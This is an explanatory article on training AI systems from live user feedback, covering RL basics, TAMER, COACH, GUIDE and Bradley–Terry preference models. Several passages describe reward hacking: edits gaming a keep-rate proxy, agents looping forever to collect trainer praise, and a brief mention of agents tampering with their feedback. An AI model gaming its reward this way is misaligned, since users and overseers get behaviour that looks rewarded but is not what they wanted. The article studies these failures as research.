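# Learning human preferences from real-time user feedback, and where the feedback misleads

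## What real-time user feedback is and how a system learns from it

Learning from real-time user feedback means training an AI system on the reactions of the people using it. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant for a change, the assistant proposes an edit, and the software records whether the programmer keeps or deletes it. The company gathers many of these records, converts them into scores, and adjusts the model so that edits like the ones people kept become more likely. It then releases the adjusted model to the same programmers, whose reactions are used in the next round of training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop of this kind at the company Cursor that can deliver a new version every five hours.

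Learning from user feedback is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good edit is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that in many applications success is hard to define formally and hard to measure, but people can often tell whether they like what they got. However, the training process has access only to the user's reaction, and the fact that somebody kept an edit doesn't establish that it was good.

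### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of these loops use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the parts using a thermostat that is meant to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current situation, here the room's temperature. The action is what the system does next, here turning the heater on or off. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action in each state. The reward is the number that training tries to increase, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off more or less at random. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy toward choices that led to more reward.

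What counts is the total over time, not just the next reward. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that chance might do. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. With $\gamma = 0$ nothing beyond the present step counts at all.

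Whether an action is good depends on later rewards as well as immediate ones. If the room is at 60°F, turning the heater on earns no reward this minute because the room is still too cold, but it is still the right move. The usual measure of this is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in that situation, counting later rewards.

The standard setup for language models is much simpler, as Lambert explains. The state is a prompt, the action is the whole reply, the reply gets one reward, and there is normally no discounting. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the reply has no effect on which prompt comes next. In live use, however, a reply affects what the user types next, and perhaps whether they come back.

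The thermostat gets its reward from a thermometer, but no instrument measures how helpful an answer is. A person could in principle score every action, but Kaufmann and colleagues say this is usually impractical because it takes too much effort, training has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores. The common solution is a reward model, a second model that learns from a limited amount of human feedback to predict the feedback people would give. It can then score as much behaviour as training needs. Some systems skip the reward model and turn the user's keypress directly into a reward. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model this way, pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion, while making some other edit or going ten seconds without pressing Tab counts as rejecting it.

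A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end up in the places where the mistakes are. Training therefore usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the KL penalty (after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

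where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. Suppose the starting model gives reply A half the time and reply B the other half, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best trade-off is to give A about 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is to give A practically always. So the penalty does not stop the policy from following the reward model, it only sets a price.

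*DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, omits the penalty for moving away from the starting model, on the grounds that such a model may have to move far from it anyway. But DAPO's reward is a rule that compares the model's answer with the known correct one, and user feedback rarely comes with a known correct answer.

Before adopting a new version, a company often runs an A/B test. It gives the old version to one randomly chosen group of users and the new version to another, then compares the groups on some measure, such as the share of edits that survive in the code. Because users are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the version, but the test cannot show whether the measure was the right one to use.

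### Kinds of feedback

The simplest feedback to ask a person for is approval, a judgment of whether the system's last action was good or bad, given its expected consequences. A trainer who says "good" when the thermostat turns the heater on at 60°F is approving of the warmth they expect to follow, before the room is warm. This makes their judgment closer to an advantage than to a reward. Because the person judges each action without another to compare it to, they also have to remember their standard and apply it consistently.

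Preference feedback avoids this by asking for a choice between two or more behaviours or replies. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a rating as mapping one behaviour to a number, for instance from 1 to 10, and a comparison as yielding only "better", "worse" or "equal". Comparisons are generally easier to give, and Kaufmann and colleagues say they are less biased and inconsistent than ratings, but each one carries very little information.

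Implicit signals are behaviour that the learner treats as feedback although the user did not mean it as a rating, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a question or closing the window. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, also count facial expressions, which matter more for robots than for chatbots. These signals take no extra effort from the user and arrive in huge numbers, but their meaning is often unclear. A programmer might delete an edit because it is faulty, or delete a good one because the plan changed, and the record would be the same. Kaufmann and colleagues use Milli and Dragan's earlier distinction between people who are trying to teach and people who are simply getting on with their task. The two groups may act differently even when they want the same thing, so a learner can go wrong by mistaking one for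 the other.

Users also give feedback in written replies. A reply such as "No, use the older library" contains both a verdict and a correction, so it conveys far more than a thumbs-down. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that real use rarely produces a numerical reward and mostly produces text, which standard reinforcement learning cannot use directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as the training signal, without a reward model or preference labels.

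A system can ask for explicit feedback, or users can volunteer it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put people in virtual reality with a moving robot. One group gave feedback on how the robot moved around them only when the system asked, and the other gave it whenever they chose. The volunteered feedback was a better guide to how safe people felt, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards. This result about robots and personal space may not carry over to a product with millions of users, where the people who volunteer feedback are a self-selected group.

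### Who gives the feedback, and how fast it counts

Much of what people know about training on human feedback comes from paid annotators rather than users. An annotator judges replies to someone else's request, usually with written guidelines and some time to check. An end user is working on their own task, so they know what they meant by the request and may find out whether the answer worked, but they aren't trained to judge replies and have no obligation to do so carefully.

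Feedback also differs in when it arrives. In the older pattern, a company collects the labels first, trains on them, and then releases a model that no longer changes. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts with comparisons to train the reward model, then 31,000 prompts to optimise the language model against it. The model was then ready for users, and the method included no step for training on their reactions. The timing of feedback doesn't depend on who gives it. A company can store its users' ratings for months before using them, and it can hire annotators to label fresh replies while a training run is under way.

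Learning during deployment provides on-policy data, which is feedback on the behaviour of the same version of the system that is being trained. This benefit accounts for much of the hurry to deploy new versions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that their method for computing each update is only valid for actions sampled from the current policy. After an update, all the data they have describe the previous policy, so they can only get more on-policy data by putting the new model in front of users.

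"Real time" can mean seconds or hours. A trainer watching a robot presses a button within seconds of a move, and the robot's policy can change before its next attempt. Products learn more slowly. Users of Cursor's code-completion model accept or ignore a suggestion in seconds, but rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step takes an hour and a half to two hours. The coding assistant's cycle takes about five hours. These slower systems also pool the reactions of very many people, so individual users can't expect the model to respond to them in particular. A robot with one trainer does adjust to that person, but the person also adjusts to the robot. Coroiu and colleagues single this out as a difficulty, because the robot is learning from someone whose behavior keeps changing.

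### From what people value to what the system does

Feedback, whether fast or slow, affects a system's behaviour through a series of steps, many of which Metz and colleagues formalise. A person has preferences, and an interface takes a measurement, such as a click or a slider position. The learner uses the measurement to estimate a reward, and the policy follows the estimate. They also note that there may be no true reward function to estimate where preferences are subjective and possibly inconsistent. Dividing the person's part of the process more finely gives five steps, each of which can fail in its own way.

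1. The person values something, such as code that works and that a colleague can still read next year. Those values may be unsettled, or the system itself may change them.
2. The person judges what the system did. They may judge wrongly, because they cannot see the outcome or because a flattering reply is pleasant to read.
3. The person gives a signal. It may misreport the judgment, whether from politeness or from a wish to manipulate the system.
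4. The learner infers from many signals what people want. It may misread them, for example by taking silence for satisfaction.
5. The optimised system acts on that inference. It may arrive at behaviour that earns a high reward and that the designers did not want, which is known as reward hacking.

The chain is also a loop, because the person next sees and judges the behaviour it produces. An error in the policy can therefore shape the feedback that was supposed to correct it.

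From the second link onward, the training process relies on a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of what one cares about. The keep rate stands in for good code, and a reward model's score stands in for the opinion of a person who never saw the reply. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy, is the general warning about proxies. Its popular form is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

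Before an assistant is trained on the keep rate, the rate may be a sound proxy, since people probably do keep good edits more often. Training then favours anything that raises the rate. Better code raises it, but so do tiny changes that nobody would bother to delete and long ones that nobody has the patience to check. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general pattern as behaviour that earns reward because it usually goes along with the real objective, although it has no value in itself. The optimiser receives only the rate, so it cannot distinguish between these routes and will take whichever is easiest. The keep rate can therefore be a poor measure of the trained model even if it was a fair measure of the earlier one. How far a proxy can be pushed before it stops tracking the real objective depends on the proxy and on the strength of the optimisation, and researchers have measured it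 in some cases.

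## Learning from approval given while the agent acts

In the simplest setup, one person watches one agent and presses a key for "good" or a key for "bad" while it works. Researchers have studied this for about two decades, mostly with games and small robots. The agent receives each keypress as a number, and the designer has to decide what the number means. It could be a judgment of the last action, a reward for the agent to accumulate, or a comment on whether the agent is improving. Each interpretation leads to a different algorithm, and how well the algorithm works depends on how people use the keys.

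### TAMER: predicting the trainer's verdict

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that treats a trainer's numerical feedback as a judgment of the agent's action. Since the trainer's approval already takes the action's expected consequences into account, the agent doesn't have to work out long-term effects. It only has to predict the signal the trainer would give for each action it could take next, which is an ordinary regression problem.

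TAMER keeps a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ of the signal the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. In the 2009 experiments the model was linear, $\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the state and action and $w$ is a list of weights. At each time step the agent does the following.

1. It reads the trainer's signal $h$ since the previous step.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it moves the weights to shrink the prediction error: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\phi)\,\phi$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
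3. It takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

When $h$ is zero the agent skips the update, since the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone. The third step is greedy, so the agent may need the trainer's punishment to make it try anything other than the action with the highest predicted signal. A good trainer punishes a bad action until its predicted signal falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries.

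Reaction time complicates the second step. In Mountain Car, one of the two test tasks, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to gather enough speed to climb one of them. It chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer presses a key the car has moved on. Knox and Stone spread each signal over the recent steps, giving each step a share equal to the probability that the trainer meant that one:

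$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of the trainer's delay, and step $i$ lasted from $t_i$ seconds ago to $t_{i-1}$ seconds ago. The density is zero below 0.2 seconds because nobody reacts faster than that. For Mountain Car, it was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. With steps of 0.15 seconds, the latest step then gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

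Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game. A genetic algorithm from earlier work eventually reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and learned practically nothing in the first 500. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better.

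*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) explains that human feedback is rich because each signal indicates whether an action was good in the long run, but flawed because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. A programmed reward is correct by definition, but it may arrive only at the end of a game. The paper tests eight ways of combining a trained TAMER model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and some of them beat either one alone. These methods only help where somebody can program the reward, and people often turn to human feedback because nobody can program one.

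### Praise bias and looping

TAMER is myopic. It picks the action with the best predicted feedback now and ignores later feedback, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. A standard reinforcement learner would instead add up the feedback it expects in future. Whether adding up future feedback is a good idea depends on how people give it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and treated the trainer's signals as ordinary rewards. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also attach a reward to an object, such as the bowl, by clicking on it, but the algorithm treated these rewards like any others.

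All but one participant taught Sophie the task, but they used the feedback channel in ways the algorithm couldn't interpret. Although the instructions said that messages were feedback, 15 of the 18 participants praised the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint that Sophie should pick it up next. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most participants already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still mostly making mistakes. Some said in interviews that they thought the agent would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that the design may have discouraged criticism, because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to a negative signal and people may have concluded that it was ignoring them.

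Generous praise is harmless if the agent only uses it to compare actions. It can be ruinous if the agent adds it up. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for every step that looks reasonable, and the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, with a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering about for ever in a reasonable-looking way is worth

$$0.5 + 0.5(0.99) + 0.5(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

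while walking to the goal in five steps is worth about 3.4, bonus included. The agent does best by never finishing. In this example, looping pays as soon as the discount factor exceeds two thirds. A myopic agent standing next to the goal compares 1.5 for finishing with 0.5 for another lap, and finishes.

Real trainers create such loops, which Knox and Stone (2014) call positive circuits in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In a small grid world where the goal was at least 19 moves away, 86.6% of trainers produced them. Performance was best at low discount factors and collapsed as the factor approached 1. At high factors, the agents that did well had trainers who gave the most negative reward, as one would expect if surplus praise caused the poor performance. Every earlier project that Knox and Stone reviewed had discounted human reward more steeply than is normal for programmed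 rewards, apparently without anyone remarking on the pattern.

Myopia has a price. The trainer has to approve or disapprove of individual moves, and can't simply reward the agent for arriving and leave it to find the way. If somebody then blocks the usual route, a myopic agent knows which moves earned praise but not what they were for. (Training only on immediate approval is also a proposed protection against agents that tamper with their feedback.)

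Knox and Stone found another solution, at least for simple tasks, which was to make the task continuing, so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and the rewards kept coming. In the example above, finishing every five steps for ever is worth about 70, compared with 50 for wandering, so the agent goes to the goal. In the grid world this worked even at a discount factor of 0.99, and the agents could then learn where the goal was, not just the sequence of moves. However, this required an agent that could recalculate the value of every cell many times per step. When the agent updated mainly the cells near its current position, as most practical learners do, the surplus of praise caused trouble again, even in the continuing task.

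### Feedback depends on how the agent already behaves

An agent that learns a model of the trainer's signal needs that signal to be reasonably stable, whether or not the agent adds up praise. Knox and Stone suspected from the start that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they wanted a model that could keep adapting. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested directly whether the signal is stable.

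In one experiment, online workers had to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. Each worker learned beforehand whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. After every move, the worker set a slider between −50 (a scolding or a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats), with 0 for doing nothing.

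The dogs weren't learning. In the first two rounds each dog behaved according to its label, and in the third they all took the alright route. The researchers compared the feedback on the first move of the third round, which was the same move from the same cell in all three groups.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
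| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to praise the move when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. The bad group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So no fixed function of state and action can describe these trainers' feedback, but TAMER's regression fits such a function.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which also measures an action against the current policy. Their data fit this only roughly. When an alright dog takes its usual route, the advantage is zero, yet workers who saw this gave the harshest average feedback, perhaps because they were tired of seeing no progress. The experiment strongly supports the claim that feedback depends on the policy, but gives weaker support for the advantage as the right formula.

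Feedback based on the advantage matches some sensible habits of animal trainers. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 in the long run. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1, and the trainer would praise it as a step in the right direction. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −1, and the trainer would scold the learner for taking it. The advantage of the best action shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can stop praising what the learner already does.

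### COACH: feedback as an estimate of the advantage

If a trainer's signal estimates the advantage, a learner can use it to adjust the policy directly, without first modeling the trainer. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues derived from their finding, works this way.

The derivation starts from the policy gradient, a standard result about how to change a policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected discounted reward $\rho$ goes up:

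$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ there and then following the policy. An agent can't sum over all states and actions, but it samples them by acting. Since it takes each action with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, it divides by that probability to avoid counting common actions too often. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient divided by the value, so the agent averages $Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$.

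Next, subtract from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ its average over the policy's own choices, $V^\pi(s)$. This leaves the average update unchanged: the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and any amount that is the same for every action cancels. What remains is $Q^\pi - V^\pi$, which is the advantage. A normal actor-critic algorithm trains a second model, the critic, to estimate it. COACH puts the trainer's signal $f$ in its place:

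$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Praise makes an action more likely in the state where the agent took it, and criticism makes it less likely. If a trainer adds the same bonus to every action in a state, the bonuses cancel out on average, which gives some protection against a bias toward praise. This holds at least as long as each signal counts only for the action it was about.

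In practice a trainer often wants to comment on more than one action. COACH therefore keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones fade:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The delay $d$ compensates for the trainer's reaction time, which MacGlashan and colleagues put at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the record fades. Their test robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they used a delay of six steps. For ordinary praise and criticism, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's share halved in under half a second. For a special reward of +4, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, which increased the half-life to nearly four minutes and let the trainer reward a whole sequence of actions.

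COACH treats silence differently from versions of TAMER that count it as 0, such as Knox and Stone's 2014 variant. Suppose a trainer praises an action twice, with a value of 1 each time, sees that the agent has learned it and says nothing the next eight times. In such a version of TAMER, the action's average signal is now 2/10, or 0.2. If an alternative averages 0.3, the agent switches to it, even though the trainer was silent because they were satisfied. (An agent that updates its averages after every step would switch earlier, after the fifth silence.) In COACH the update is proportional to $f$, so silence changes nothing. With two actions, equal starting odds and a step size of 0.5, the two praises raise the action's probability from 50% to about 62%, and the silences leave it there.

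The original TAMER avoids this problem because it skips steps without feedback, but weak praise can have the same effect. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove off. The model had learned to predict more than one reward, so the predicted value of staying fell below that of driving. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried on the robot in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and trained accordingly.

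### Conditions under which COACH fails

The derivation of COACH requires feedback that behaves like an advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH still settles on a policy, but possibly a poor one, when the trainer instead gives the immediate reward of each step, or gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one.

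COACH's update doesn't include the discount factor. A trainer who judges advantages has already weighed later consequences against immediate ones, but the other two kinds of feedback don't include that weighing, so COACH values a distant reward as much as an immediate one. In an example based on theirs, going left earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 now and nothing later. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH still learns to go left because it compares 14 with 10.

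Shah and colleagues fix this in a variant called E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent. However, the proof for right-or-wrong feedback sums an infinite series of ones, so it doesn't cover tasks that stop at a goal, where the looping problem could return. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that forever alternates a correct step with a wrong step back would collect about 50 in total, while one that takes five correct steps to the goal would collect about 4.9. The problem didn't appear in their test on a ten-by-ten grid, where E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. Their results also show that TAMER handles right-or-wrong feedback well but fails when trainers give only the immediate reward, because it doesn't account for future rewards. They cite behavioural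 evidence that people rarely give that kind of feedback.

So none of these algorithms is best for every trainer, and a designer usually can't know in advance which kind of feedback a person will give.

### Neural networks and larger groups of trainers

The next step was to replace the hand-built features with neural networks that learn from images. Deep TAMER did this for TAMER's model of the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did it for COACH, and its agents learned tasks in Minecraft from raw pixels with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

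A large network normally needs far more data than a person can supply in that time, so Deep COACH reduces how much feedback it needs. Before the trainer arrives, part of the network learns to compress and reconstruct images from the game, and that part then stays fixed. The agent also stores each stretch of play that ended in a feedback signal and reuses it for many updates. The policy changes in the meantime, so the stored feedback is no longer on-policy data. Deep COACH corrects for this by weighting each old action by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the agent took it. This accounts for the change in how often the agent takes the action, but it can't account for changes in the feedback the trainer would give, even though the method is based on the observation that feedback depends on the current policy.

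Most of these studies had very few trainers, often the designers themselves. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithms. They rated the agent continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale, instead of pressing keys, as it bowled, searched a maze for treasure or chased an opponent in hide-and-seek. A continuous signal also makes the delay in feedback easier to handle. GUIDE shifts all ratings by a fixed two seconds for bowling and one second for the other games. After ten minutes the person left, and a network that had learned to imitate their ratings rated the agent for another ten minutes.

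GUIDE goes back to treating feedback as a reward. It adds each rating to the game's own reward and trains at a discount factor of 0.99, the setting in which Knox and Stone found looping. Training in the maze games still worked, probably because episodes last at most 15 seconds and the game subtracts 1 point per step. That penalty cancels even the highest possible rating, so an agent can't gain reward by wandering. In a task without such a penalty, looping could return.

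In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the two maze games, the 15 trainers with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same algorithm without human feedback. The average over all 50 trainers also beat that baseline by a large margin, and an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. The comparison with Deep TAMER somewhat favors GUIDE, because GUIDE also received the game's reward while Deep TAMER learned from the ratings alone.

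The differences between trainers matter as much as the averages. People who were better at mentally rotating shapes and fitting pieces together trained better agents. People with quicker reactions got better results in hide-and-seek, probably because their ratings came closer in time to the moves they meant to rate. The trainers presumably all wanted the agent to win, but some conveyed that goal better than others through their feedback, and the learner could not correct for the difference.

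Another weakness of the imitation network is that it relies on a person rating the same behaviour the same way throughout. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the ratings from this study and found that the same person often gave similar behaviour quite different scores, so they compared only ratings given within a few seconds of each other.

Work with physical robots is at an earlier stage. For their review, Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records and found only 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people trained a robot and researchers measured the effects on both the people and the robot. Most were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured how safe people felt. Researchers usually used human feedback to refine a policy that had already learned the basics in simulation, because live feedback alone was not enough to produce a competent robot.

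Coroiu and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, in which volunteered feedback was the better guide to how safe people felt, also bears on praise bias. When the system asked whether the robot had kept enough distance, 93% of the answers were positive, compared with 78% when people chose when to give feedback. The prompts produced more data, about nine answers per person instead of five, for no measurable extra effort, but the additional answers were less informative. Coroiu and colleagues suspect the timing made answers more positive, because the prompt appeared just after the robot had successfully delivered a crate. They also blame the wording, since an automatic stop prevented collisions and so the distance was always literally "sufficient". Part of people's apparent tendency to praise may therefore come from how and when a system asks for feedback.

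### Whether trainers can tell that their feedback helped

Unlike a stored dataset, a live trainer can watch the updated agent, notice that it has got worse, and correct it. This safeguard works only if people can recognise a bad update, and Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found in *Assessing Policy Updates* that they often can't.

In their study, 280 people watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava, and pointed out the moves they would have made differently. The system then picked, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that agreed best with the corrections so far. Participants knew the scoring rules, and the researchers told them that an update could make the agent worse. In the group that had to accept every update, 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score over 18 different boards.

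The other participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just given their corrections. This group rejected only 42% of the updates that were harmful overall, which is worse than chance. The new agent often did improve on the corrected board, and people probably took this for general progress. Another group saw the two agents on a board where the agents' scores differed most, and rejected 72.7% of the harmful updates. Yet the first group rated their display higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

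The better display is hard to copy because the system found the most revealing board by comparing the two agents using the true score, and designers usually rely on human feedback when no such score exists. They could instead look for situations where the old and new agents act most differently, but a large difference in behaviour may not matter to the user.

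## Learning from comparisons between behaviours

Raters can compare two behaviours without sharing a scale for scoring them. A strict rater might score two replies 2 and 3, and a generous rater might score them 4 and 5, but they could still agree that the second is better. Each rater also judges both behaviours at about the same time, so whatever standard they hold that day applies to both.

Measurements support this, though the advantage isn't huge. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. When annotators compared pairs, each person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in language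 models that judged attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The stronger of two models gave so many 0s and 9s that half the pairs were tied, but its rankings produced ties less than 3% of the time.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that scores such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be cheaper to collect than comparisons, and that comparisons help most once it is clear which few candidates are in contention.

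### The Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning needs numbers, so a learner has to turn choices back into rewards. The usual tool is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each behaviour a reward $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two behaviours have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

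To fit the rewards, training minimises the average surprise at the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(r_{\text{chosen}}^{(k)} - r_{\text{rejected}}^{(k)}\right)$$

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Each choice changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater didn't choose. Choosing B, the less expected answer, therefore narrows the gap by 0.73 units, while choosing A widens it by 0.27. These changes balance when people choose A 73% of the time.

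The model therefore infers the size of a preference from how consistently people choose. If every rater prefers the reply without a typo, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is infinite, even if the typo barely matters. Designers normally constrain the fit to keep such gaps finite, but this can't recover how much people cared.

### What the model assumes

Bradley–Terry assumes that all choices reflect a single fixed scale, but real preferences don't always fit one. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) reports how users of a search engine for scientific papers chose between six ways of ranking results. Method A beat B 55% of the time, and B beat D 56% of the time. On a single scale those gaps add up, so A should beat D about 61% of the time, but it won only 54%. Preferences can even run in a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, which no set of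 rewards can reproduce. This can happen when a different quality decides each comparison.

Pooling comparisons from different people causes a related problem. Suppose leaving an allergy warning out of a recipe is worth 1 point to 60% of users, and including it is worth 10 points to the other 40%. The warning is worth more on average, 4 points against 0.6, but the recipe without it wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes an earlier general proof that Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average chance of winning, not by their average value, when the learner draws pairs uniformly and doesn't observe something that preferences depend on.

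The learner may not be able to detect the disagreement either. If a reply wins half its comparisons, everyone may be indifferent, or half the raters may love it and half hate it. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the learner can't identify the mix of preferences in a group from pairwise choices alone and needs rankings of three or more replies.

The loss also treats each comparison as independent evidence. If one contractor labels a thousand pairs and always favours the longer reply, the model is trained as if a thousand independent judgements had favoured length, although they all reflect one person's habit.

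Finally, the model assumes that raters' preferences don't change. Comparisons still work well if a rater becomes stricter, because the strictness affects both options. But a rater who first prefers an agent that explores, and later one that heads straight for the goal, makes contradictory choices between the same two behaviours.

### A reward model trained alongside the policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the Bradley–Terry model to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Its method ran three processes at the same time.

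1. The policy acted and learned, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The system cut clips of one to two seconds from the policy's recent behaviour and showed them in pairs to a person, who chose one, called a tie or said that they couldn't compare them.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

The model could learn to score individual steps from choices between clips, because a clip's reward was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. Unlike a TAMER trainer, the person didn't have to judge the long-term value of a move, because the reinforcement learner computed that from the predicted rewards.

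Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of a choice then becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which stays between 5% and 95%, so one mistaken answer can't produce an enormous loss.

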